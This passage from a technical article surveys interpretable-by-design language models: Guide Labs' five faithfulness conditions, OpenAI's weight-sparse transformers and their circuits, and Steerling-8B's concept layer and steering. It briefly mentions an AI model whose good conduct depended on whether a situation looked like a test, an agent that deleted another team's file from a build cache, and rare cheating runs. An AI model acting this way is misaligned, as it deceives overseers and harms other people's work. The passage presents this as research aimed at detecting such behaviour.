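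3. **Evidence that the explanation is faithful**, meaning that it matches what the model really computes. If researchers have labelled some internal quantity "position of the coin", changing that quantity should send the agent somewhere else.
4. **Predictions for situations outside the tests.** "It runs right" implies that the agent will miss a coin placed in the middle of a level, and developers could work that out before anyone had built such a level.
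5. **A way to correct what they find**, whether by editing the model, changing its training or starting again, followed by another inspection to see if the correction worked.

Training stories, which Hubinger proposed in 2021, are a precedent for the first item. A training story has two parts. The training goal describes how the process the developers hope to get would work, not only what it would achieve. The training rationale explains why the planned training should produce that process rather than another. For CoinRun, the training goal might be "find the coin in the picture and steer towards it", and the rationale "only the coin earns points". Once written down, this rationale has an obvious flaw, because running right earns exactly as many points on these levels. The flaw is obvious partly in hindsight, but having to write a rationale at least gives a developer a reason to look for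 such flaws.

A description of acceptable processes should state what an output must and must not depend on, rather than require a model to work the way a person would. The network that added numbers by trigonometry used an acceptable process, for example. For a general-purpose model, nobody could list everything a good answer ought to depend on, so a short list of prohibitions is more practical. For instance, developers could require that a model's good conduct not depend on whether the situation looks like a test. Anthropic's researchers found this kind of dependence in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

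### Five conditions for a readable model

The second and third items, coverage and faithfulness, need exact definitions before anyone can design a model to satisfy them. The company Guide Labs has proposed some. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, start from explanations that divide up a model's score for a possible output. Each concept gets a share, and whatever is left over is the residual:

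score = sum of the concepts' contributions + residual

They call a model inherently interpretable, for a given kind of explanation, if its training procedure produces models that meet five conditions.

**Nativeness** requires the quantities named in the explanation to be part of the computation that produces the output, which is close to Gao and colleagues' causal test. Many existing methods don't meet this requirement. A common example is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to detect a concept from a model's activations. A probe can be perfectly accurate even if the model doesn't use the information the probe detects.

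**Agreement** requires the explanation to predict what will happen when someone changes the model's input or one of its concepts. Let Δℓ be the change in the score that researchers observe when they make the alteration and run the model again, and let Δ̂ℓ be the change they calculated beforehand from the explanation alone. Then

|Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ

In words, the prediction may miss the observed change, in either direction, by no more than a tolerance ξ chosen in advance.

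**Validity** limits those alterations to kinds the model was trained to handle. To measure how much a word matters, researchers often replace it with a blank, such as a row of zeros. If the model wasn't trained on inputs with such blanks, its output may change more because the input is unusual than because the word is missing. Guide Labs avoids this problem by training its model on text with words masked out.

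**Interpretation** requires the human description of each concept to be accurate. **Coverage** requires the named concepts to account for at least a fraction ζ of the prediction, and the residual to be reported.

Suppose a model gives "referee" a score of 4.0 as the next word. The explanation attributes 1.8 of this to a concept labelled "sports" and 1.2 to one labelled "rules", leaving a residual of 1.0. Removing "sports" should therefore lower the score by 1.8. When researchers remove it and run the model again, the score falls by 1.7. The prediction was off by 0.1, so agreement holds if the tolerance is 0.2 and fails if it is 0.05. The two concepts account for 3.0 of the 4.0 points, or 75%, which meets a threshold of 70% but not one of 80%. The definition doesn't set the tolerance or the threshold, so whoever relies on the explanation has to decide how much error and how much residual they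 can accept.

Madsen and colleagues group the first three conditions as causal faithfulness and the last two as semantic faithfulness, and a model can have the first without the second. In their example, a quantity labelled "sports" also carries hidden information about gender. The explanation still correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the quantity, so it passes every numerical check. But a person who reads the label "sports" would not know that gender was affecting the output. This problem, called concept leakage, is serious for safety because the hidden information may be what an inspector was looking for.

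The paper acknowledges that the conditions are also narrower than the phrase "inherently interpretable" suggests. They guarantee answers to particular questions about an output but don't make every neuron and attention head understandable. Guide Labs meets the agreement condition with a tolerance of zero by adding a layer of concepts whose contributions sum to the final score. This layer doesn't explain how the rest of the network computed that the concept "sports" was present.

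The five conditions also do not establish whether a process is a good one. A version of the coin agent whose moves depended on a clearly labelled concept "towards the right" could satisfy all five, and it would still run past the coin. It fails only when judged against a description of acceptable processes, which developers have to supply themselves.

Validity is also in tension with the need for predictions outside the tests, because it is guaranteed only for the kinds of change that training covered. The failures in CoinRun appeared when something changed that training had held fixed. An explanation may well remain accurate in new situations, but the conditions don't guarantee it, so experiments have to establish how far it can be trusted.

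### Replacing the original network

An older, stricter standard, from 2019, requires a network that people can read and that can replace the original with no loss of accuracy. It has no tolerance or coverage threshold, because the readable network replaces the original entirely. Large language models are far from meeting this standard. When a sparse autoencoder stood in for one set of GPT-4's activations, the predictions became much worse, and most of the model remained as unreadable as before.

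How much meeting the stricter standard shows depends on which network the developers release. If they release the readable one, people can inspect the computation that users will rely on. But if they release the original and keep the readable one as an explanation of it, equal accuracy is weak evidence that the explanation is correct, because two networks can have nearly the same accuracy and still give different outputs on individual cases. On the original CoinRun levels, a readable network that sought the coin would have matched the agent's score but been a wrong explanation of how the agent worked.

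Guide Labs' conditions are better suited to the second situation because they test predictions about what happens inside the model when something changes. They are also achievable for models of a useful size, but they leave an unexplained residual. Coverage of 75% may be enough for someone who wants to know why a chatbot recommended a film. It is less reassuring for someone looking for cheating that occurs in fewer than one run in a hundred, because a mechanism that seldom operates contributes almost nothing to the average and could lie entirely in the unexplained 25%. To find such cheating, developers would need to examine the residual on the outputs where a failure would do the most harm.

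## Training a model with very few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained the sparse model that contains the quotation-mark circuit, along with others of different sizes. Leo Gao led the project at OpenAI. A connection with a weight of zero passes nothing on, so nobody has to explain it. The wiring, meaning which internal parts supply information to which others, becomes easier to read.

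### Cutting connections during training

The models resemble GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Most have eight layers and a residual stream 2,048 numbers wide. They learned only Python code, which other OpenAI models had written and part of which was deliberately simple and repetitive. Each training step has two parts:

1. The optimiser, the program that carries out gradient descent, adjusts the weights in the usual way.
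2. In every weight matrix, the training program keeps the largest weights, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction.

That fraction starts at 100%, falls steadily over the first half of training (the first 80% for the largest, sparsest models), and then stays fixed. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is left.

Training determines which connections the model has as well as how strong they are. A weight that has been zero for a while can return, because the optimiser keeps calculating updates for it. Suppose a matrix may keep only two nonzero weights, currently 0.50 and −0.03. The next update moves the −0.03 to −0.02 and raises one of the zeros to 0.04. The program then keeps 0.50 and 0.04 and sets the −0.02 to zero.

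The researchers left one part of the model dense, a table of which token tends to follow which. This table is easy to interpret, and without it the model would have to use its few weights to memorise common pairs. They also allowed only about one in four activations to be nonzero at each point in the model. Some limit on activations helped, but too strict a limit made the models worse without making them any easier to understand.

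The limit on weights discourages superposition because it makes connections scarce instead of neurons. In the colour example, the network stored red, green and blue in two neurons. Red needs a connection to one neuron, while green and blue each need connections to both, so writing the three colours takes five connections and reading them back takes another five. With one neuron per colour, writing and reading take three connections each. An ordinary network has a fixed number of neurons and can use every connection between them, so sharing neurons between concepts helps it. In a weight-sparse network, the number of connections is fixed, and the researchers can add neurons without raising it. Superposition is still possible, but spreading a concept over several neurons uses up connections that could have lowered the loss elsewhere.

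### Extracting the circuit for a task

To measure how readable the models were, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which a model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of Python code. In one, the model has to continue a loop's first line with "in" if the line began with "for", or with a colon if it began with "while". In another, it has to decide from a file's name whether a program should open the file for reading or writing.

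The researchers then looked for the smallest part of the model that could do each task. They describe the model as a set of nodes joined by edges. A node is one neuron, one channel of an attention head (a single number that the head computes), or one place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The search goes as follows:

1. Every node gets a mask, which is a switch controlled by a number between −1 and 1. If the number is positive, the node stays in the circuit.
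2. Nodes outside the circuit are frozen at their average value over the training text. They still make their usual constant contribution, but carry no information about the current input.
3. The model's weights stay as they are, and a second round of training adjusts only the masks. A switch has no slope for gradient descent to follow, so the program borrows the slope of a smooth curve.
4. The program then adjusts the number of nodes until the loss on the task is 0.15.

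The quantity that the third step tries to make small is

task loss + penalty × number of nodes kept

A loss of 0.15 corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. Guessing evenly between the two answers would give a loss of 0.69. The search is sensitive to its settings, which the researchers tuned by running it 256 times for each combination of model and task.

Averaged over the tasks, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar loss on the training data. When the researchers did the reverse, freezing the circuit's nodes and leaving everything else running, the model did the task very badly. These tests show that the circuits are small and that the tasks depend on them, but they are weaker evidence that a circuit works in the same way as the full model. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*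 (Drori, 2026) mostly reproduced the difference in size but found circuits that work differently from the full model.

A model of a given size gets smaller circuits as it becomes sparser, but it also gets worse at predicting code. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better. Training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

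### How the string-closing circuit works

The circuit that closes a string with the right quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough for the researchers to draw all of them. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another registers its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

An attention head computes a key and a value for each earlier token, and a query for the current one. It copies mainly the values of the tokens whose keys best match the query. Here the neuron that detects quotation marks supplies the key, and the neuron that registers their type (positive for double, negative for single) supplies the value.

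The query seems to be the same whatever the input. To test this, the researchers fixed it at a single value across all the training text, which raised the loss by 0.000026 per token. Setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147. So a constant accounts for most of what the query does, though not quite all.

The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and this circuit uses 9 of them. By comparison, a single neuron in a dense model of the usual width reads from 2,048 places and writes to 2,048. Gao and colleagues think the connections are few enough that someone could have worked out this circuit without knowing the task in advance. That would be valuable before a deployment, when the most worrying behaviour may be one that nobody thought to test for. They are less hopeful about the circuit that counts brackets, whose six channels have 283 connections.

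A part may also have one meaning on the test examples and another on other text. The researchers checked the node that carries the attention head's output for this. Across the whole training set, it was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero everywhere else. They chose this node because its meaning was so clear, and they report that some of the circuit's other nodes have no single meaning.

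### A circuit that is only partly understood

Another task requires the model to remember a variable's type. A program might begin by defining a variable called "current" as an empty set or an empty string, then add something to it many lines later. The correct code is ".add" for a set and "+=" for a string, and nothing near the end of the program shows which type the variable has.

Gao and colleagues believe the model solves this in two steps. When the variable is defined, an attention head copies its name, "current", onto the token for the set or string. When the name appears again later, a second head uses it to find the token that carries the same name and copies the type from that token.

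Together, the two heads use seven channels, with 100 connections to the rest of the model. The researchers inferred the two moves from the circuit but didn't fully separate it into parts that each have one meaning. In more complex circuits like this one, a concept is often spread across several nodes that also have other functions, though much less than in a dense model. OpenAI describes such explanations as partial but still predictive of the model's behavior.

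This task also shows why the researchers froze the removed nodes at an average. A common alternative is to run the model on two nearly identical programs, one with a set and one with a string, and swap activations between them to see which swaps change the answer. Because both programs use the same variable name, swapping the activations that carry the name changes nothing. This method would leave out the name tag, even though the second head couldn't find the right token without it.

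### Bridges to an existing model

Weight-sparse models are far more expensive to train and run than dense models of similar ability, so few developers would want to release one. Gao and colleagues therefore tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one.

The researchers trained the sparse model together with a series of bridges, one before each attention block and each MLP block. Each bridge has an encoder that turns the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that turns them back. Training rewards accurate translation and also rewards hybrid runs whose final prediction matches the one the dense model would have made alone. In some hybrid runs, the dense model computes the first few layers, a bridge translates the result, and the sparse model computes the rest. Others start in the sparse model and finish in the dense one. Ideally a run could switch back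 and forth between the models at every layer, but there are too many combinations to train on, so each run switches only once.

If the bridges work, a change to a readable part of the sparse model should have a predictable effect on the dense model. The researchers tried this twice, on a dense model with four layers:

- **Quotation marks.** They gave the models a string that opened with a double mark. In the sparse model, they shifted the channel that records the type of mark towards its value for a single mark. They then translated this shift across the bridge and added it to the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark.
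- **Colons.** In Python, a line reading "while True" ends with a colon, and a line reading "return True" doesn't. The sparse model has a channel that is strongly negative on lines beginning with words such as "if" and "while". The researchers gave the models a "return True" line and moved this channel towards its value for "while True". The dense model became more likely to write a colon, although the effect was weaker than for the quotation marks.

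These results are good evidence that the dense model contains a counterpart to each of the two channels and uses it to choose the next token. They don't show that the two models compute these quantities in the same way, or that the rest of the dense model has a counterpart in the sparse one. The researchers picked both channels by hand and call the work preliminary. A bridged model also explains the dense model but doesn't replace it, so developers who release the dense model still need separate evidence that the explanation is faithful.

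### Larger models and other kinds of sparsity

The original method has not scaled much. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still described it as a challenge to keep these models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. To reduce the computation required, OpenAI had suggested extracting sparse circuits from dense models and finding more efficient ways to train interpretable ones. Other groups have since made progress on both.

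Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start with a trained dense model and replace each weight matrix W with the product of two sparse ones:

W ≈ A × B

This creates a new layer of units between A and B. A determines the few places each unit reads from, and B determines the few places it writes to. The researchers can switch these units off one at a time, as Gao and colleagues did with nodes.

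Researchers replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in the smallest version of GPT-2 with sparse versions, then retrained the remaining nonzero weights. The retrained model reached a loss of 3.44 using 21 million tokens of text. A model with the same number of nonzero weights, trained from scratch by OpenAI's method, reached 3.45 using 2.9 billion tokens. On two of four tasks, the circuits found in the two models were roughly the same size. On the other two, switching off the circuit in the model trained from scratch barely affected its answers, whereas switching off the retrained model's circuits affected its answers on all four tasks.

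That is a large saving, but the replacement model is much less sparse than OpenAI's sparsest ones. It has 26.8 million nonzero weights, nearly a third as many as the original matrices had. Yan and colleagues also applied the method to Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion weights, but replaced only one of its matrices, so the rest of that model is as hard to understand as before. They warn that their units can interact and don't always have a single meaning.

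Another approach makes attention sparse but leaves the weights dense. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) give every pair of tokens a gate that is either open or shut. They then continue training an existing model to use as few open gates as possible while keeping its loss below a set limit. The pressure to close gates increases while the loss is under the limit and eases when the loss goes over.

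They tested this on OLMo-7B, which has 7 billion weights and is far larger than any of the models OpenAI trained. They allowed its loss to rise from 2.25 to 2.29. On average, only 0.44% of the connections between tokens remained open. Circuits for particular tasks needed up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer edges. The second figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 16, because these edges join whole attention heads and MLP blocks, while OpenAI's join single neurons and channels. Sparse attention makes it easier to see where information moves, but it doesn't show what the neurons do with it.

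*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) focuses on the neurons. Its five-layer model was trained on simple children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, and only the 8 most active ones pass anything on for any given token. To check whether the neurons had clear meanings, the researchers had a language model describe 100 of them and then use the descriptions to predict which new passages would activate each one. The predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing.

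Korznikov and colleagues also traced individual predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98%. Eleven neurons are enough to reproduce 95% of that probability. Some respond to the last words of the prompt, some respond to Jack's hunger, and some make verbs more likely. But when the researchers switched off those eleven and left the others on, "eat" kept about a fifth of its probability, so other neurons can partly replace them. Each of these circuits explains a single prompt, whereas OpenAI's string-closing circuit covers a whole task.

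Limiting activity in this way may require a smaller increase in model size than limiting weights. In these small models, cutting the active neurons from 64 to 8 required layers only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss the same. Many large models already use a related form of sparsity called a mixture of experts, which divides neurons into groups and uses only a few groups for each token. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) examines 12 such models and links this selective use to easier interpretation, although it says that some superposition probably remains. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) combines small expert groups with sparse activations, in a design meant to suit existing hardware. Gao and colleagues hope to combine experts with sparse weights, partly because AI chips are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers and are poor at handling scattered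 ones.

### From quotation marks to goals

Even when models are made bigger, someone still has to explain their circuits. Gao and colleagues explained three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple. Each took a researcher about a day, which included removing leftover nodes and running experiments to check the description of each node. They expect circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large, and say that AI may have to do much of the explaining.

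In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried this on one of OpenAI's released models. For each weight in a sample, their program sets the weight to zero and records where the model's predictions change. A language model then writes a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". To test the rule, the program restores the weight only where the rule applies. The rule passes if this undoes at least three quarters of the damage and restoring the weight everywhere else undoes no more than a quarter.

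On text that the language model hadn't seen, about 15% of the nonzero weights had a rule that reliably passed. The figure was 9.6% for another sparse model, 1.5% for a dense model of the same design, and 0.4% for Pythia-70m, an older dense model. Some of the rules were more precise than a description of the whole neuron. For example, one neuron responds to numbers, and its nine incoming weights include separate ones for one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

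The comparison clearly favours sparse models, but 85% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's model still had no reliable rule. The true share of understandable weights is probably higher, because the rules could refer only to nearby tokens. For example, one weight in the string-closing circuit stops the model from closing a string too early. When rules could use only the current token, the best one for this weight failed completely, since a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. When rules could also use the previous eight tokens, the program found one that passed. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that even a perfect rule is a limited explanation, because it describes when a weight matters but not what it computes.

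All the circuits so far concern small, well-defined choices. After Leo Gao posted a summary on the AI Alignment Forum in 2025, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked there how the method could scale to the goals and principles that a model uses to make important decisions. Those goals and principles presumably involve many more parts than two neurons and two attention channels.

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers could avoid explaining a frontier model in full by training a bridged sparse model on a narrow set of important situations, such as those involving deception or the pursuit of goals, and using it as part of the evidence that the frontier model is safe. Nobody has yet shown that this works. Developers would also have to know which situations to include, which they wouldn't need to know if they could find a circuit just by following its connections. The researchers also acknowledge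 a more basic uncertainty, that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

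## Passing predictions through named concepts

A sparse model has fewer connections to explain, but people still have to work out what each part stands for. With a concept bottleneck, developers instead choose the concepts first, and the network has to base its output on them.

Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020, for classifiers. Suppose a network has to name the bird in a photograph. An ordinary network goes from pixels to species with no readable stage in between. A concept bottleneck model does it in two steps:

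1. **Input to concepts.** The network gives each concept on a fixed list a value, such as 0.9 for "red breast" and 0.1 for "hooked beak".
2. **Concepts to output.** A simple formula, in the original design a weighted sum, turns those values into a score for each species.

Training requires photographs labeled with both the species and the concepts. The concept loss measures the network's error on the concepts, and the prediction loss measures its error on the species. If the network labels a robin as a hawk because its value for the beak is wrong, a person can see the error, correct the value and run the second step again.

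In the strict version, the second step receives only the concepts. Gao and colleagues note in their survey of models that are interpretable by design that this often makes predictions less accurate, because the list leaves out information the task needs. If nobody listed tail length, the second step can't distinguish two species that differ only in tail length. The problem is much worse for language, because the next word can depend on the topic, the tone, the grammar, the spelling conventions and whether a bracket is still open, and nobody could list everything that matters. Language models with a concept bottleneck therefore also have a channel for information that the labels miss. This channel may contain concepts that the model learns without labels, a residual, or both.

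The largest model of this kind is Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion weights and comes from Guide Labs, the company that proposed the five conditions for an interpretable model.

### Labelling a trillion tokens

To train Steerling-8B, Guide Labs needed an enormous amount of text with concept labels, and no existing list of concepts was broad enough. Madsen and colleagues describe the system they built to produce one:

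1. They sampled 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic papers, mathematics and code, and cut them into 44 million passages of roughly 150 to 256 tokens.
2. A language model gave each passage about 10 to 15 short tags. A passage about a Pokémon game, for example, got "gaming", "shiny-mechanics", "informational-guide" and "neutral". This produced some 14 million different tags.
3. A program sorted the tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning. The researchers discarded about 17,000 clusters that a language model had rated as incoherent.
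4. A language model named the remaining clusters and merged near-duplicates, which left about 33,600 concepts. The researchers added short lists of tones, demographic references and categories relevant to alignment, for a total of 33,732.
5. They trained a smaller model to assign these concepts to any passage, and ran it over 1.5 trillion tokens of text.

The last step made the labels less relevant. On a scale from 1 to 5, a language model gave the smaller model's labels an average relevance rating of 2.94, compared with 3.50 for labels taken directly from the original tags. A missing label may mean that the concept is absent or that the smaller model overlooked it. The names did well in a small human study.

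### How an output score adds up

Steerling-8B generates text by filling in masked tokens. It works through the text in blocks of 64 tokens, selecting which position in the block to fill next, so it doesn't write strictly from left to right. Madsen and colleagues chose this approach partly because a concept usually spans several words.

Up to its last layer, the model is a fairly ordinary transformer. But before it converts its final state, the list of numbers it has computed for a position, into token scores, it splits that state into three parts:

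final state = known concepts + discovered concepts + residual

The model has 33,732 known concepts, which have labels, and another 101,196 discovered concepts, which it learned without labels. For each concept, the model computes an activation between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by a direction learned for that concept. The residual is what remains of the final state after subtracting all of these products.

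The step from the final state to the scores is linear, so every concept makes its own separate contribution to the score of every token:

contribution = activation × how strongly the concept's direction favours the token

Here is an example with invented numbers, for the word "deposit" in a letter about a rented flat:

| Part | Contribution to the score of "deposit" |
|---|---|
| Known concept "tenant–landlord law" | 3.0 |
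| Known concept "formal tone" | 1.5 |
| A discovered concept | −0.5 |
| Residual | 1.0 |
| **Total** | **5.0** |

If someone removes "tenant–landlord law" and leaves everything else alone, the score will fall from 5.0 to exactly 2.0, as expected. This requires keeping the residual at its old value. If the program recalculated the residual as "whatever remains", it would absorb the missing 3.0 and the score would return to 5.0. Removing the concept also changes the scores of other words, so the new probability of "deposit" depends on those changes too.

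The sum is exact because of how Guide Labs defined the residual, so the parts would add up even if the concepts were meaningless and the residual contributed nearly all of the prediction. The important quantity is the concepts' share of the prediction, which Madsen and colleagues measure by comparing the sizes of the three parts, ignoring their signs. In the example, the known concepts contribute 4.5, the discovered concept 0.5 and the residual 1.0, so the concepts' share is 5.0 out of 6.0, or 83%. For Steerling-8B, the average share on text kept out of training was 87.6%, rising to 89.3% after Guide Labs trained the model to follow instructions.

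These percentages combine known and discovered concepts, so they don't show how much of a prediction passes through concepts that had labels. Ignoring the signs of the contributions can also overstate the concepts' role. If the known concepts contributed 5, the discovered ones −5 and the residual 1, the concepts' share would be 91%, even though they cancel out and the score equals the residual.

Guide Labs names the discovered concepts after training, by looking at which tokens each direction favours most. A name chosen this way describes what a concept does to the output but doesn't establish what in the text activates it. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) gives examples such as a concept for British spelling, one for the word "you" in six languages and one for broken characters. On a coherence score calculated from the model's representations,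 discovered concepts mostly fall between 0.20 and 0.30 and known ones between 0.35 and 0.45.

*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier version of the design that had no residual. When Guide Labs later trained a smaller model without one, its predictions were clearly worse from the start of training. Removing the residual from the finished Steerling-8B does much less damage, with only a small effect on several benchmarks, according to Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026). That is encouraging, but benchmarks could easily miss rare outputs that depend on the residual.

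### Training the model to use its concepts

Four losses shape the model. One is the usual penalty for predicting the wrong token. The others train the concept layer:

- **The concept loss** compares the known concepts with the labels. A label applies to a whole passage, so the program calculates the probability that the concept appears at least once in it. If a passage had three masked tokens, with activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the probability would be 1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.64. One strongly activated token is enough to satisfy a label.
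- **The reconstruction loss** trains the discovered concepts to reproduce whatever the known concepts leave out. This shrinks the residual.
- **The independence loss** discourages the discovered concepts from duplicating the known ones.

Training also blanks out the residual at random so that the model can't rely on it too heavily. In a second stage of training, Guide Labs limited each prediction to the 32 most active known concepts and the 128 most active discovered ones. Explaining a single token therefore requires reading at most 160 concepts.

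The model's values for the known concepts track their labels. The release announcement reports an AUC of 96.2% on text kept out of training. This means that when one passage has a concept and another doesn't, the model gives the passage with the concept a higher value about 96% of the time.

### Concepts that carry more than their names

A concept can match its label well and still have concept leakage, like the "sports" concept that also carried information about gender. Suppose its activation is 0.9 in passages about men's football and 0.6 in passages about women's football, and that it adds twice its activation to the score of "he". The concept then adds 1.8 in the first case and 1.2 in the second, but readers can't tell from the label that the difference reflects gender.

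Leakage happens because any extra information in an activation can help the model predict the next word, which lowers the prediction loss that the model is trained to minimize.

Guide Labs' main defence is to replace the model's own activations with the true labels during part of training. The label for "sports" is 1 in both football passages, so the final step can't learn to use the difference between 0.9 and 0.6. Koh and colleagues used true labels throughout, but a language model trained that way would be unprepared for ordinary use, when there are no labels. Steerling-8B's training began with true labels all the time, used them half the time by the middle of the first stage, and had stopped using them by the end of the second.

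An experiment on a smaller model suggests that the labels help. Madsen and colleagues had a language model rate, from 1 to 5, how well the tokens that each concept favours match the concept's name. The rating rose to about 3.7 when true labels made up half of the values, but stalled near 2.6 when the researchers phased the labels out completely during the first stage.

That rating does not test for leakage, however. A concept could be strongly linked to "goal", "match" and "referee" and its activation could still vary with gender. A direct test would check whether the activation predicts the gender of the people in passages that are all labelled "sports". Madsen and colleagues track four interpretability measures, none of which does this.

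The independence loss doesn't solve the problem either. It can change only the discovered concepts, so it can't take gender out of "sports". It also covers only linear relationships, and keeping it low was hard. It rose from 1.55 at the end of the second training stage to 2.86 after the model had learned to follow instructions, so the version that people would chat with has the most overlap between known and discovered concepts.

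CB-LLM (Sun and colleagues, 2025) also combines named concepts with an unlabelled channel. It uses far shorter lists of concepts, which Sun and colleagues defined with ChatGPT for particular datasets. The list for news stories includes world, sport, business and technology.

In such a design, information about a named concept may also travel through the unlabelled channel. If someone switches off "sport" and switches on "business", the model might then still write about football. Gao and colleagues explain that CB-LLM uses adversarial training to prevent this. One network tries to detect the concept in the unlabelled channel, while the model learns to make that detection fail. This approach is stricter than Steerling-8B's independence loss because the detector can pick up more complicated patterns. But if the detector finds nothing, a stronger one might still succeed. Removing "sport" from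 the unlabelled channel also doesn't remove information about gender hidden inside the concept "sport".

### Steering with concepts

People can also use the concept directions to change what the model writes without retraining it or altering the prompt. To steer the model towards a concept, the program adds that concept's direction to the internal state at every masked position, at a chosen layer and every layer after it.

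Madsen and colleagues tested this on 72 concepts picked at random. A language model gave each text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for how well it read. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either score is low.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
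| Steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after the second training stage | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering produced more of the concept than prompting did, but the text read much worse. About a third of the concepts, mainly less common ones, never became active, however strongly the researchers steered toward them. They concluded that the model couldn't respond to an added direction because it had never encountered one during training. In the second stage, they therefore trained it to respond by rewarding it for activating the added concept and for choosing words associated with it. Steering then did about as well overall as prompting had done before that stage. The second stage may have improved prompting too, so the last row doesn't show that the two methods are now equal.

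In a separate test in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) steered Steerling-8B towards 100 concepts, using 20 prompts for each. The average concept score rose from 0.015 to 0.783, while the quality score fell from 1.633 to 1.371. If the concept scale again runs from 0 to 2, with 1 meaning weak or indirect evidence of the concept, the steered texts expressed their concepts faintly on average. Nguyen calls the ability to steer a direct consequence of the concept layer's linear structure. The results for the 72 concepts suggest that this is only part of the explanation, because the model already had that structure when steering failed for a third of them.

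Steering towards a concept is also less predictable than removing an item from the final sum. The added direction passes through the remaining transformer layers before it reaches the concept layer, so no simple formula gives the result.

Suppressing a concept can have side effects. When the researchers subtracted the contribution of "academic and commercial publishing", unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely, because the concept had been lowering their scores. Steerling-8B now subtracts a concept's contribution only from words whose scores the concept raises.

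Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) applies suppression to safety. When the model produces something harmful, such as instructions for making explosives, an auditor identifies the concepts behind the output and suppresses them. This is faster than retraining, but it leaves the model's weights unchanged, so whatever led the transformer to activate those concepts is still there.

### What happens before the concept layer

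The 32 transformer layers do most of the computation before the concept layer receives the final state, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim to make that computation understandable. If Steerling-8B advises a tenant to go to court, the breakdown might show large contributions from "tenant–landlord law" and "formal tone", but it wouldn't show whether the model had evaluated mediation as an alternative, or why it recommended court instead.

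Ismail and colleagues also estimate which words in the prompt activated a concept. They start with a word masked, move its representation in small steps towards the real word, and add up the effect on the concept's activation. People can then trace an output back through concepts to words in the prompt, but the estimates give only each word's importance to a concept, not the computation that connects them.

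Guide Labs also offers to trace outputs to training data. The release announcement describes this as finding the data that "drove the output". Madsen and colleagues claim only that the system retrieves training passages similar to the output, without showing that those passages caused it.

Many different combinations of concepts can add up to the same final state in Steerling-8B, and so to the same scores, because the directions of about 135,000 concepts share a state of only 4,096 numbers. Similarly, in the earlier example of three colours in two neurons, red, green and blue together at full strength left both neurons at zero, just as no colour at all would. The model's breakdown is only one of the possible combinations. The labels are a reason to prefer it for known concepts, but discovered concepts have no labels.

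A sceptical forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, argues that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even though the concepts have no causal effect on its output. This is an opinion rather than an experimental result, and it is wrong about the last step, where removing a concept does change the scores. It is more persuasive about the earlier layers, because the transformer could determine the word first and then activate the concepts that usually go with it, and the breakdown would look the same.

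The choice of concepts also matters. Madsen and colleagues say that their concepts mostly describe what a text is about. Science accounts for 38% of them, and technology and social science for 15% each, while only 8 of the 33,732 labels are categories relevant to alignment. For the agent that deleted another team's file from the build cache, a concept layer like Steerling-8B's might show that "file management" contributed to the deletion command, which is already obvious from the command. Developers would want to know whether the model had detected that the file was in use. One of the 101,196 discovered concepts might track this, if someone could find it. But the model might use that information only in its earlier layers, while choosing which file to delete, in which case the information might not reach the concept layer.

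## Other readable structures for a model

A concept layer like Steerling-8B's needs an enormous amount of labelled text, and people still can't read the computation that comes before the layer. Designers who can't produce those labels, or who need to understand that earlier computation, can use other structures.

In their 2026 survey of built-in interpretability, Gao and colleagues sort designs by what makes them transparent. Codebooks belong with concept bottlenecks, because both make a model work through a limited set of concepts. Backpack models split a prediction into separable parts, and expert modules divide up the computation. Bilinear layers fit best under functional transparency, their category for designs whose mathematical operations people can follow. Researchers have tested most of these designs only at small or moderate scale.

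### Backpack models

In an ordinary transformer, a word's effect on the output depends on everything around it, so a correction that works in one sentence may fail in the next. Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, gave each word 16 sense vectors, lists of numbers that are the same in every sentence. To predict the next word, the model computes

o = Σ αⱼₗ cⱼₗ

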